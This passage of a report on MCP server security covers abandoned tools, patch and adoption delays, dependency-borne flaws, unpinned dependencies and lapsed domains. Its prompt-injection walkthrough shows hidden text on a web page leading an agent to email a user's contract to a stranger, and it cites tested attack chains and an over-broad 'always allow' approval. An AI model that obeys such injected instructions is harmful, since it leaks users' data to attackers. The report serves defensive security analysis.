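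Servers also need upkeep for reasons that don't apply to a small library. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official servers in which 89% relied at least partly on an existing web service's programming interface, and 92% of the tools simply passed requests on to it. If the service changes its interface, the tool breaks even though its own code hasn't changed. A connector to someone else's calendar service therefore can't be finished for good the way a temperature converter can. Servers also have to keep up with MCP itself, which is still changing.

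Companies maintain many of the most-used servers, which is a reason to expect less neglect. Servers that Stein classed as official, meaning that registered companies had published them, offered only 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. A company that sells a service has paid staff, knows in advance when its own interface will change, and has a commercial reason to keep the connection working. It can still drop the server when its plans change.

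A tool that only passes requests on also contains little code, so there is less to go wrong and a new maintainer can learn it quickly. Guo and colleagues report that most servers are under 50 megabytes and 100,000 lines, but those limits are too high to show that the typical server is tiny. Finally, AI makes code easier to repair as well as to write. An owner who would once have ignored a bug report might now hand it to an AI assistant. Stein recorded each server's description only once, so the data can't show how long servers written with AI help last compared with others.

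The reasons to expect more abandonment apply mainly to the long tail of tools with few users each, while the main reason to expect less applies to the small group of official servers. The 61% estimate for npm as a whole is therefore probably a better guide to the long tail than the 15% estimate for popular packages. Even 15% may be too high for official servers, since volunteers wrote many of the popular packages.

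### A few servers get most of the use

Stein matched 3,854 servers to download records from npm and PyPI. On npm, the top 1% of servers (13 servers) received 79% of downloads, and the top 10% received 93%. PyPI downloads were less concentrated, with 43% going to the top 1% and about 75% to the top 10%.

Agents may therefore rarely call most neglected tools. Even if maintainers had abandoned every server outside the top 10%, those servers would account for only about 7% of downloads on npm and 25% on PyPI. The share of servers that are neglected can thus greatly overstate how often agents run neglected code. The abandoned servers in this example would still have had between 5 and 20 million downloads across both registries in 16 months.

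Because of this skew, losing the maintainer of one of the 13 leading npm servers could affect more people than losing the maintainers of thousands of obscure servers. The npm data showed that popularity alone doesn't prevent such a loss.

Download counts are only a rough measure of how often agents call a tool. They include repeated installations by automated systems, and a server that somebody installs once may run every day or never. They leave out remote services and code that people copy straight from a repository. Stein's dataset also has no download records for four fifths of its servers, some of which may have many users.

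The concentration could also weaken as agents choose more tools for themselves. People often install servers that others recommend. Anthropic's tool search doesn't factor in popularity, so in a large catalogue a server with ten users can rank above one with a million. If harnesses let agents search whole public directories this way, agents may start calling little-used tools that few people would have chosen.

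## How long a known flaw stays open

A user's exposure window is the time they spend running software with a publicly known flaw. Its length depends on the maintainer, who has to write and publish a fix, and on the user, who has to install it. In well-maintained open-source packages, users cause most of the delay. If a package is abandoned, the window stays open until the user removes or repairs the tool.

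### The parts of the exposure window

For someone who is already running the faulty version when the flaw becomes public:

exposure window = patch latency + adoption latency

Patch latency is the time from a flaw's public disclosure to the release of a version that fixes it. Adoption latency is the further time until the user runs that version. People who find flaws often tell the maintainer privately first, so a fix may come out before disclosure. Patch latency is then zero, but anyone who hasn't updated by the disclosure date is still exposed.

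| Step | Maintained package | Abandoned package | Maintained remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | Often done before disclosure | Never happens | Up to the operator |
| Publishing the fix | Usually quick, but apparently about a year for Markdownify | Never happens | Up to the operator |
| Installing the fix | Up to each user, often months | Nothing to install | No action by users |

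Once a tool is abandoned, its known flaws stay open indefinitely because nobody is left to write a fix. When a remote service is fixed, every user gets the fix at once because the operator updates the only copy. But Padilla found that some operators leave their servers running after abandoning the code, and users can then protect themselves only by disconnecting.

### How quickly maintainers publish fixes

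Active maintainers usually fix flaws quickly. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports that Decan and colleagues (2018) studied flaws in 269 npm packages and found that a fix took 11 days on average. The paper also summarises research on 1,396 flaw reports for Python packages, which found that maintainers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

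More recently, *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) mapped the dependencies of about 1.08 million npm packages and found 1,515 known flaws in them. About 83% of the flaws had a fix before they appeared in the public databases, 10% got one afterwards, and 7% had none. The median fix came out 19 days before the flaw was published. The researchers note that npm's security process gives developers time to prepare a fix, and that maintainers often repair flaws in routine releases without mentioning security.

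The median time from the first release containing one of these flaws to its fix was 59 months, and the median time to its publication was 71 months. Most of this period falls outside the exposure window because the public didn't know about the flaw. But such long delays suggest that existing packages contain many flaws that nobody has reported yet.

The 7% without a fix probably understates the problem for abandoned packages. A flaw gets into the databases only if somebody looks for it and reports it, and few people examine code that has few users.

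Even widely used packages leave many bug reports unresolved. *What About Our Bug?* (2025) examined 30,340 bug reports for 500 of the npm packages that other software depends on most. The median project had a responsiveness rate of 70%, and the middle half of projects ranged from 55% to 89%. These reports covered bugs of all kinds, and maintainers may treat security flaws more urgently.

### How slowly users install them

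Decan and colleagues estimated that it takes almost 14 months for half of projects to install a patch for a vulnerable dependency. Kula and colleagues (2018) found outdated dependencies in 81.5% of 4,600 GitHub projects. Of the developers they surveyed, 69% said they had left a vulnerable dependency in place because they didn't know about the flaw.

Miller and colleagues chose one security patch from each of 442 popular npm packages and tracked 3,857 active projects that were using a vulnerable version. By September 2023, more than two and a half years after the last of these patches came out, 44% of the projects had installed the patch. Those that installed it took 8.5 months on average to do so.

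This sample leaves out projects that accept compatible new versions automatically, since their developers don't have to do anything. The researchers estimate that automatic updating would deliver roughly 70% of security patches immediately. A start command ending in "@latest" has a similar effect for an MCP server, while pinning the version prevents automatic updates.

Java developers are also slow to adopt fixes. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) measured how long packages took to adopt fixes for libraries they used directly. The median was 151 days in the 46,536 cases where a fix was already available, and 249 days in another 3,313 cases where apparently no fix existed at disclosure.

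Users may also hear about a fix late. GitHub reviews security advisories before sending alerts about them, and *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) describes the time between a patch and this review as a race between attackers and reviewers. The wait tends to be shorter when maintainers publish the advisory through GitHub than when it comes from the US government's database.

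Some users now delay updates on purpose. In 2025 and 2026, npm, several other package managers and GitHub's update service Dependabot added "cooldown" settings, which make the software wait before accepting a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) explains that the aim is to avoid malicious releases, which someone may detect during the wait. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless it exempts them.

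### Why an average over fixed flaws misleads

Some flaws are still open when researchers stop collecting data, so how long they take to fix is unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes maintainers seem to fix flaws faster than they do.

Suppose five MCP servers each have one publicly known flaw. The maintainers of servers A, B and C release fixes after 10, 20 and 60 days. The maintainers of D and E have left, so nobody will fix those flaws, but the researchers don't know this. They have watched D for 100 days, and E, whose flaw became public more recently, for 30.

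The fixed flaws stayed open for an average of 30 days. Including D and E at their current ages raises the average to 44 days, which is still too low because neither flaw has been fixed yet.

A survival curve uses all five cases. It shows the estimated share of flaws still open after each number of days. The usual method, called Kaplan–Meier, lowers the curve each time a fix comes out:

new share open = old share open × (1 − flaws fixed that day ÷ flaws open and under observation just before)

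| Day | Event | Open and under observation just before | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A fixed | 5 | 80% |
| 20 | B fixed | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | Data on E ends | 3 | 60% |
| 60 | C fixed | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 100 | Data on D ends | 1 | 30% |

The curve first falls below 50% on day 60, so the median time to a fix is 60 days, twice the average over fixed flaws. The curve then stays at 30% because nobody fixes any more flaws. This 30% is lower than the true share that will never get a fix, 40%, because the method assumes that E is as likely to get a fix as the servers still under observation after day 30. A survival curve can therefore also be too optimistic if the flaws with the shortest records are the ones nobody will fix.

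Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes a search for flaws in open-source projects using its model Claude Mythos Preview. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. The average leaves out the 455 that were still unpatched. Many of those were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches to follow.

### Fix times for MCP servers

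The main evidence on MCP servers is the July 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues, who tracked the 53 flaws in 45 servers described earlier. Maintainers had repaired 41 of them, in 37.3 days on average. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. If those 12 had been repaired that day, the average for all 53 flaws would be about 50 days. The true average must be higher because the 12 were still open.

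Several features of the study make these numbers uncertain:

- Popular servers are overrepresented. The researchers found 18 of the flaws by searching the problem reports of 100 servers chosen for their GitHub stars. The other 35 came from the US government's vulnerability database, which depends on somebody having examined the server.
- The clock stops when a maintainer changes the code, not when a new version reaches users.
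- The paper gives averages but no medians or survival curve. A few slow cases can raise an average far above the typical time. Householder and colleagues, for instance, found that public attack code appeared a median of 2 days after disclosure but a mean of 91 days, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*.

The study also contains little information about abandoned servers. Maintainers had responded to reports of nine of the 12 unfixed flaws but had not repaired them, and only three reports had received no response. The 37-day average therefore covers servers that still had a maintainer.

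The repairs were substantial. On average, a fix changed 203.6 lines of code across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. A few large rewrites may account for much of this, but a user with no programming experience would struggle to make even a typical repair to an abandoned server. Four of the 41 repaired flaws (9.8%) were still exploitable, so a release described as a fix doesn't always end the exposure window. (Shi and colleagues also propose a defence that changes tool descriptions instead of code.)

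Researchers don't agree on how many MCP flaws are publicly known. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched public vulnerability records up to February 2026 and accepted 24 flaws, 11 of them in servers. Shi and colleagues counted 35 in servers from a similar search. Both numbers are very small for an ecosystem with tens of thousands of servers. Automated scans by Hasan, Li and colleagues flagged general vulnerabilities in about 137 servers. Even allowing for false alarms, many flaws in MCP servers are probably still unreported.

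### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Finding a flaw used to take an expert days or weeks, but AI has made it much easier. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites, which took six hours. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. They also report that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system kernel, thinks the flood of AI-prompted patches may have peaked.

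Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. An email by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
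| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The 12% is not a final patch rate, because many of the reports were recent in November. But at least 967 (61%) of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had gone more than five months without a known patch, even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group.

Some of these reports may not need a patch. Anthropic had sent most of the May reports to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. But security firms that reviewed 6,376 of the findings confirmed 94% as real, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Maintainers also decide not to fix some real flaws, and Anthropic may miss patches released without an announcement. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low patch rate strange and criticised the company for withholding details.

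Checking reports takes much of the maintainers' time. Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, describes this in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Each report takes hours or days to assess. Few include a fix, but fixing a flaw is usually quick once it is confirmed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting because they needed more time to design patches.

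Better reports can reduce this work, but only if someone is there to read them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Some measurements suggest that attackers are getting faster. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5 days, and the mean fell from 61 to 28.5 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). These times cover only flaws that attackers used, and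 Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's national incident response centre, collected evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws. For the 2,389 that they could date as exploited after disclosure, the median time from disclosure to exploitation was 298 days. This figure is probably much longer than Rapid7's five days because their data include old flaws that attackers were still using years later. Most of their exploitation dates are the days a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks may have begun earlier. For an abandoned tool, late attacks matter as much as fast ones because attackers can still use an unfixed flaw after 298 days.

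In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI (1.3%). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws. The true share may be higher, because many of the flaws may have been public for only a short time and attacks on little-used software can easily go unnoticed.

### Why unmaintained tools are hit hardest

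Maintained software can become safer when flaws are easier to find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.7 model helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through a service for businesses. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the businesses were repairing their own code. A company that publishes an MCP server for its own product can also repair its own code.

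Flaws in an abandoned tool are just as easy to find as flaws in a maintained one, but there is no maintainer to fix them. By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within the 90 days. The deadline gives an active maintainer a reason to hurry. If the maintainer has left, the deadline passes without a fix, and attackers can learn about the flaw once it is published while users have no patch to install.

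Keeping the flaw secret might not protect users for long. Stenberg receives duplicate reports because several people run the same AI tools on the same code, and an attacker could run those tools too.

Little-used tools once had some protection because searching them for flaws was rarely worth an expert's time. If a search takes a few hours with free models, an attacker can examine many such tools, including ones that nobody has maintained for years. Attackers may still prefer popular software, where one flaw gives them access to more victims.

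AI can also write fixes for tools without a maintainer, but someone still has to check each fix and get it to the people who run the old version.

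## How a flaw in one component reaches the agents that use it

A flaw can reach an agent through code that the agent's user has never heard of. Most commonly, a tool the agent calls depends on another package that contains the flaw. Developers also copy flawed code or make the same mistake independently, and in those cases no record links the affected tools. In agents, a flaw can also spread through the model's context, because a vulnerable tool's output enters that context and can influence how the model uses every other tool.

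### The dependency graph

Researchers represent a registry as a graph, with a point for each package and an arrow from each package to every package it uses. Suppose a calendar server uses a web library, and the web library uses a small package that reads web addresses. The web library is a direct dependency of the server, and the address package is a transitive dependency. If the address package has a flaw, the web library and the server both inherit it, even if the server's author doesn't know the address package exists.

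*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) derives two measures from this graph. A package's reach is the number of packages that depend on it, directly or transitively. In the example, the address package has a reach of two. The second measure is the number of packages that a user implicitly trusts by installing a given package. For the calendar server, that number is two. In 2018 the average npm package had 2.8 direct dependencies but about 80 in total, from about 40 maintainers. Of the registry's 676,539 packages, the five with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents.

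Even a trivial dependency can do serious damage because JavaScript gives every package the full privileges of the program that loads it. A package that only formats dates can read the same files as the server that uses it.

Other registries have the same structure. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan, 2024) summarises a comparison of seven registries between 2012 and 2016. In that comparison, most packages with dependencies had few direct ones and many transitive ones, and fewer than 17% of the packages that others used had more than 80% of the dependents. npm grew from 462,000 packages in April 2017 to 4.9 million in October 2024.

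### How many packages inherit a known flaw

Zerouali, Mens and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities*, worked out which dependency versions a user would have received by installing the latest release of each package on 12 January 2020. They covered 748,026 packages on npm and 94,671 on RubyGems, the Ruby registry, and checked every dependency against Snyk's vulnerability database. They did the same for 24,593 popular GitHub projects.

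| Share with at least one vulnerable dependency | npm | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Packages, any dependency | 42.1% | 39.0% |
| Packages, direct dependency | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| Packages, transitive dependency | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| GitHub projects, any dependency | 79.0% | 74.1% |

An earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40% of npm packages relied on vulnerable code. It counted only flaws without a patch and ignored which version a package used. Zerouali and colleagues got a similar result, but they checked versions and included flaws that already had a fix.

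The project figures are six years old, but *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) reports a similar share in one industry. Of 494 construction-software repositories, 395 (80.0%) had dependencies with known vulnerabilities. The main scan did not finish for another 410 repositories in the sample.

A small number of packages cause most of this exposure. On npm, 50 packages accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities that Zerouali and colleagues found in dependencies. The typical vulnerable package exposed 21 others, while the worst exposed 213,851.

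Packages also become more exposed as they age, even if nobody changes them. When their latest versions came out, 6.8% of the npm packages had a direct dependency with a publicly known flaw. By January 2020 the share had risen to 15.7%, because people had since found flaws in versions that once looked safe.

An abandoned package can also block an existing fix. Suppose the maintainer of the address package repairs a flaw in version 2.0, but the web library accepts only versions below 2.0 and has no maintainer. The calendar server will keep receiving the flawed version unless its author replaces the web library or overrides its version limit. This may be common. On npm, 97% of vulnerable transitive dependencies had fixes for all their known flaws. Yet across both registries, only 22% of the flaws that packages inherited through transitive dependencies had a fix within the same major version,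 which shouldn't break the packages using it.

Guo and colleagues describe a "supply-chain monoculture" in which many MCP servers rely on the same libraries. These include the official software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for building servers and the applications that connect to them. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a flaw in the Python SDK that could expose users' sign-in credentials to a malicious server.

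Updating a shared component doesn't always remove the flaw. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK. One flaw could send one user's answers to another user. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), three of the five remain open after the update unless developers also change their own code or settings. An abandoned server built on the SDK would therefore stay vulnerable even if its user installed the new version. The advisories concern software that communicates over the web, so most servers that run on a user's own machine aren't affected.

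### Flaws that the dependent never triggers

A vulnerable dependency doesn't always make the program that uses it vulnerable. A library might have one function that resizes images and another, flawed function that unpacks archives. A server that only resizes images never runs the flawed function. Security researchers call a flaw reachable if some chain of calls leads from the program's starting points to the flawed code.

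Ordinary scanners compare the names and versions of a program's dependencies with a database of known flaws, without checking for such a chain. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites an audit in which 92.0% of the alerts from this kind of scan were false. Checking whether the program used the flawed functions removed 61.9% of the false alerts. If that check removed no genuine alerts, about 43 of every 100 alerts would remain, and 8 of those would be genuine.

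False alarms make serious warnings easy to miss. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), developers complained of "too much noise" in security notifications.

Reachability checks can miss real chains of calls and so undercount the flaws that a program can reach. Static checks analyse code without running it, but Python code often determines which function calls which only while it runs. If a check misses one call, it also misses any code reached only through that call. *When Static Reachability Says No* compares "not reachable" verdicts with what programs did when they ran, and finds verdicts that were wrong. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023), a study of Maven, treats the count of reachable flaws as a lower bound because the analysis can miss calls, and describes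 the count of vulnerable dependencies as an overestimate.

For agent tools, "reachable" should include anything that a malicious web page could cause the model to request. Checking reachability also does not protect against malicious packages, which can run code during installation, before the program calls any of their functions.

### Why pinning a server does not pin its dependencies

Pinning an MCP server to an exact version keeps the server's own code the same, but the packages it uses can still change. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found this in the company's lab. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, though nobody had touched its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

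A flaw can spread because of how packages declare their dependencies. An author usually specifies a range, such as any version from 1.2 up to but not including 2.0, and the installer picks a version from that range when it runs. A developer can keep the versions from changing by publishing a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including dependencies of dependencies. The file can also list a hash of each package, a short code that changes if the package's contents change.

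One community server in Corelight's lab had such a lock file, but the harness started the server with uvx, a tool that downloads and runs Python packages, and uvx did not use the file. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions of about 60 packages again from the declared ranges. Most launches reused a stored copy of the environment and changed nothing. For one server that started 162 times in a week, the store held 19 different builds of the same release.

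| How the server starts | Server's own code | Packages underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version | Can change | Can change |
| Exact version, no lock file applied | Stays the same | Can change |
| Exact version and lock file | Stays the same | Stay the same |

New versions of a server's dependencies often contain fixes, so installing them can make the server safer. But an attacker who takes over a package can use a new version to reach users before anyone notices. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 popular npm packages. Stacklok, which has its own MCP products, reports in *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* that some of these packages were indirect dependencies of MCP's TypeScript SDK. A malicious release may be available for only minutes or hours, but a launcher that rebuilds its environment every couple of days could install it in that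 time.

Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The sample is small and wasn't random, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different. Zorz doesn't report malicious code in any of the 15 sets.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file with hashes and turning off update checks. None of their packages changed over two weeks and 457 launches. But frozen packages soon become outdated. On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched.

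If an abandoned server has a lock file, the file keeps the server's dependencies at the versions from the author's last work on it, including any flaws that people have found in them since. Without the lock file, the server can receive some fixes to its dependencies, but also any malicious releases. Users can avoid both problems only if someone regularly checks and updates the lock file.

### Copied and repeated flaws

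When developers copy code, they also copy its flaws, but the dependency graph doesn't link the copy to the original. A developer may fork a whole project, start from a template, or place a copy of a library inside a package. Fixing the original leaves these copies unchanged. A scanner that searches a list of dependencies for the library's name will miss any copy that isn't listed.

*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examined one way a flaw in a component can reach the software that uses it. Many popular Python packages contain copies of compiled libraries written in other languages. The researchers found 39 popular packages whose latest release included a vulnerable copy and whose Python code could reach the flawed function. For each package, they wrote a small program that called it in the normal way and confirmed that the flawed function ran.

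Several teams can also introduce the same flaw independently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each repaired server-side request forgery in an MCP server. Markdownify had the same flaw, in which a server will fetch even private addresses.

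Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws. He had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The JPMorgan case fits that explanation better than the idea that the flaw was copied. The bank had forked its server from an Amazon project, but by Mohiuddin's account the original never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so reviewing it would not have revealed the flaw. JPMorgan's version had one tool that checked addresses against an approved list and another that accepted any address.

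Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, so his five cases don't show how common it is, but they do show that well-funded teams make the mistake too. One reason may be that each team has to work out its own precautions. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the same researcher, points out that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements.

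AI assistants could spread such mistakes further, because many developers ask the same few models to write similar servers. A large share of new servers have signs of AI assistance. This makes shared mistakes plausible, but it doesn't show that servers written with AI repeat one another's flaws more often than other servers do.

When a flaw spreads through copied code or repeated mistakes, each team has to find and fix its own version, so the flaw will remain in abandoned servers.

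### How one tool's output can misdirect another

An agent's tools can affect one another even if they share no code, because the model reads all their results in one context. A prompt injection in one tool's output can lead the model to misuse another tool, with whatever access the user has granted.

Suppose an agent has an abandoned web converter and a well-maintained email server.

1. The user asks for a summary of a web page.
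2. The converter returns the page's text, including a hidden instruction to email the user's contract to a stranger.
3. The model mistakes the instruction for part of the user's request and calls a file tool to read the contract.
4. The model calls the email server with the contract and the stranger's address.
5. The email server sends the message, as it should for any valid request.

The email server has no flaw, so updating it wouldn't help. Even a well-maintained converter could pass on the hidden instruction, but neglect can increase the risk, for example if an unpatched flaw lets attackers alter the converter's output. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, warns that one compromised server affects every agent that connects to it.

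Running the converter in a container, a closed-off environment with limited access to the computer, would stop its code from reading the contract. It wouldn't stop the attack above, because the converter only has to return text, and the model then sends the email. Asking the user to approve the email could stop the attack if the user notices the wrong address.

A list of the email server's dependencies won't show this risk, because the server's code doesn't use the converter. The two tools become connected only when a user enables both in the same agent. Hashes and signatures don't help much either. They can confirm that code is unchanged, but *MCPGuard* (2025) argues that attacks on MCP have shifted from the code to how the model interprets text.

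It can be hard to find out which MCP servers an application uses. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that, unlike npm packages, which list their dependencies in a file with a standard name, applications have no standard file name for their MCP settings. The paper also reports that there is no dedicated vulnerability database for MCP servers. To assess how a flaw could spread through shared context, someone would have to list the tools that are enabled together and note which read text from strangers and which can do harm.

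### The chance that at least one tool is flawed

If each tool has the same probability p of being flawed, and the tools are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n tools is flawed is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula subtracts the chance that every tool is sound from 1. If p is 0.23, one tool is sound with probability 0.77, and three are all sound with probability 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.46. The chance that at least one of the three is flawed is therefore about 54%. With ten tools, it is about 93%.

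Real tools can share components, so their flaws aren't independent. If ten servers use the same SDK and the only possible flaw is in that SDK, either all ten have it or none do. The chance of at least one flawed server then stays at 23% however many of these servers the user installs, but the user may have ten flawed servers at once.

In npm data from Zerouali and colleagues, about 2% of all dependencies were vulnerable, and the average package had about 92 dependencies. From these figures, the formula predicts that 84% of packages would have at least one vulnerable dependency, twice the actual 42%. Some of the difference arises because the number of dependencies varies widely between packages, and some because vulnerable dependencies tend to occur together, since many packages use the same ones.

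The formula also assumes that every flaw matters. If p came from a dependency scan in which 92% of alerts were false, the share of tools with a genuine problem might be nearer 0.018 than 0.23. The chance that at least one of ten tools has a genuine problem would then be about 17%. Even a reachable flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, gets suitable input to the tool and gains something by doing so. Garrity, for instance, found little evidence that attackers had used flaws that AI had discovered.

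The formula understates the risk in one respect. It covers each tool separately, so it leaves out dangers that arise only when an agent combines tools that are sound on their own.

To estimate this combined risk, Yosef of the API security company Pynt checked whether each server in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* accepts input from untrusted sources and whether it can do something sensitive, such as run code or read files. According to Pynt (2025), 72% of the servers had a sensitive capability. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news summary of the research, reports that 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% met both conditions, which Yosef classed as high-risk.

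He estimated that the risk rises to 92% with ten servers. The summary notes that he didn't disclose his formula, although Pynt's *State of MCP Security* promises an "in-depth methodology" in the full report. The published shares allow a check. If a set of servers is high-risk whenever some server accepts untrusted input and some server, the same one or another, has a sensitive capability, then for n independent servers the chance is:

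1 − 0.87^n − 0.28^n + 0.24^n

Here 0.87 is the share without untrusted input, 0.28 the share without a sensitive capability, and 0.24 the share with neither.

| Servers | At least one flawed, p = 0.23 | At least one with both properties, p = 0.09 | Both properties somewhere in the set | Pynt's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 54% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
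| 5 | 73% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 93% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Pynt's estimates are higher than either calculation based on the shares it published. For three or more servers, they fit the simple formula with p at about 0.22, but none of the published shares match that value. Yosef may have used a different rule for combining servers or given some combinations more weight. Without the method, the 92% estimate isn't reliable, though the risk grows quickly under every version of the calculation.

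Yosef also tested some combinations with real attacks. In one, a web scraper fetched a page that an attacker had written, a second tool interpreted the text as commands, and a third ran them. This confirms that the route works but doesn't show how often attackers use it.

VentureBeat's headline, *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, presented the estimate as a forecast of attacks, and Pynt itself called the 9% for a single server an "exploitation risk" in its press release. Yosef's definition describes what a server can do, not whether it has a bug or anyone will attack it. Under it, a well-maintained server that reads email and runs code would count as high-risk, while an abandoned one with a serious flaw might not.

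## Lapsed domains, reused names and changed services

A tool can become useless or dangerous even if its own code stays the same, because it relies on a web address, an account name, another company's data, and the version of MCP that harnesses use. A maintainer renews the address and adapts the tool when a service changes. After the maintainer leaves, a stranger may acquire the address, or the service may change so much that the tool no longer does what its description says.

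### How a stranger can inherit a tool

A harness identifies a tool by its name or web address, not by the person behind it. If the name or address passes to somebody else, users' settings usually stay as they were. This can happen in several ways:

- A domain expires. People rent domain names, usually by the year, and anyone can register a name after its owner stops paying. Harnesses that still have the address in their settings then send their requests to the new owner. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary web certificate confirms only that the operator controls the domain.
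- An operator keeps the domain but gives up the rented hosting it points to. If the hosting company lets another customer claim the same endpoint, that customer receives the domain's traffic. APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) mentions breaches of this kind even at companies as large as Microsoft.
- A developer deletes or renames an account on a code-hosting site, and the old name becomes available. Its next holder can create a repository at the old address, and people who install from there get the new holder's code. The same can happen with a package name if the registry releases it.
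- A maintainer who has lost interest hands the project to a volunteer with bad intentions.

Skills can also change hands this way, because people often install them directly from a repository. Gao and colleagues could not retrieve some skills because their owners had deleted the repositories or made them private. Neither step frees the account's name, so a stranger could take over only skills whose owners had also given up their accounts.

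The new holder of an address can return any text to the model and receives whatever the agent sends, including any key that the software sends with every request. Astrix, a security company, found in 2025 that 53% of MCP servers relied on long-lived keys or tokens that people rarely replace.

A user's approval of one request can also carry over to later ones. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test by OX Security, which sells security software. A Claude Code user approved a server's request for a harmless file and chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of the setting. The test used Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, and the server was malicious from the start. But a harness would presumably also keep applying an approval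 after a server changed owners, as long as its address and tool names stayed the same.

### The event-stream handover

The best-known case in open source involved event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, but its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A stranger emailed him offering to maintain it, and Tarr gave them the right to publish new versions.

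In September 2018 the new maintainer released a version of event-stream with an extra dependency, a small package called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. A new version of flatmap-stream released in early October contained hidden code. event-stream accepted compatible new versions of its dependencies, so people who installed it after that could receive the hidden code even though event-stream itself hadn't changed. The code became active only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to users' money. Developers discovered it about seven weeks later, in late November, after a warning about an outdated function led them to it.

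Many abandoned projects recover after being handed to a volunteer. To outsiders, a rescue and a malicious takeover look alike for a while, since both bring a new maintainer, new commits and a new release. Event-stream would have scored higher on any activity-based measure of maintenance after the handover than before it.

### How many MCP servers are on lapsed domains

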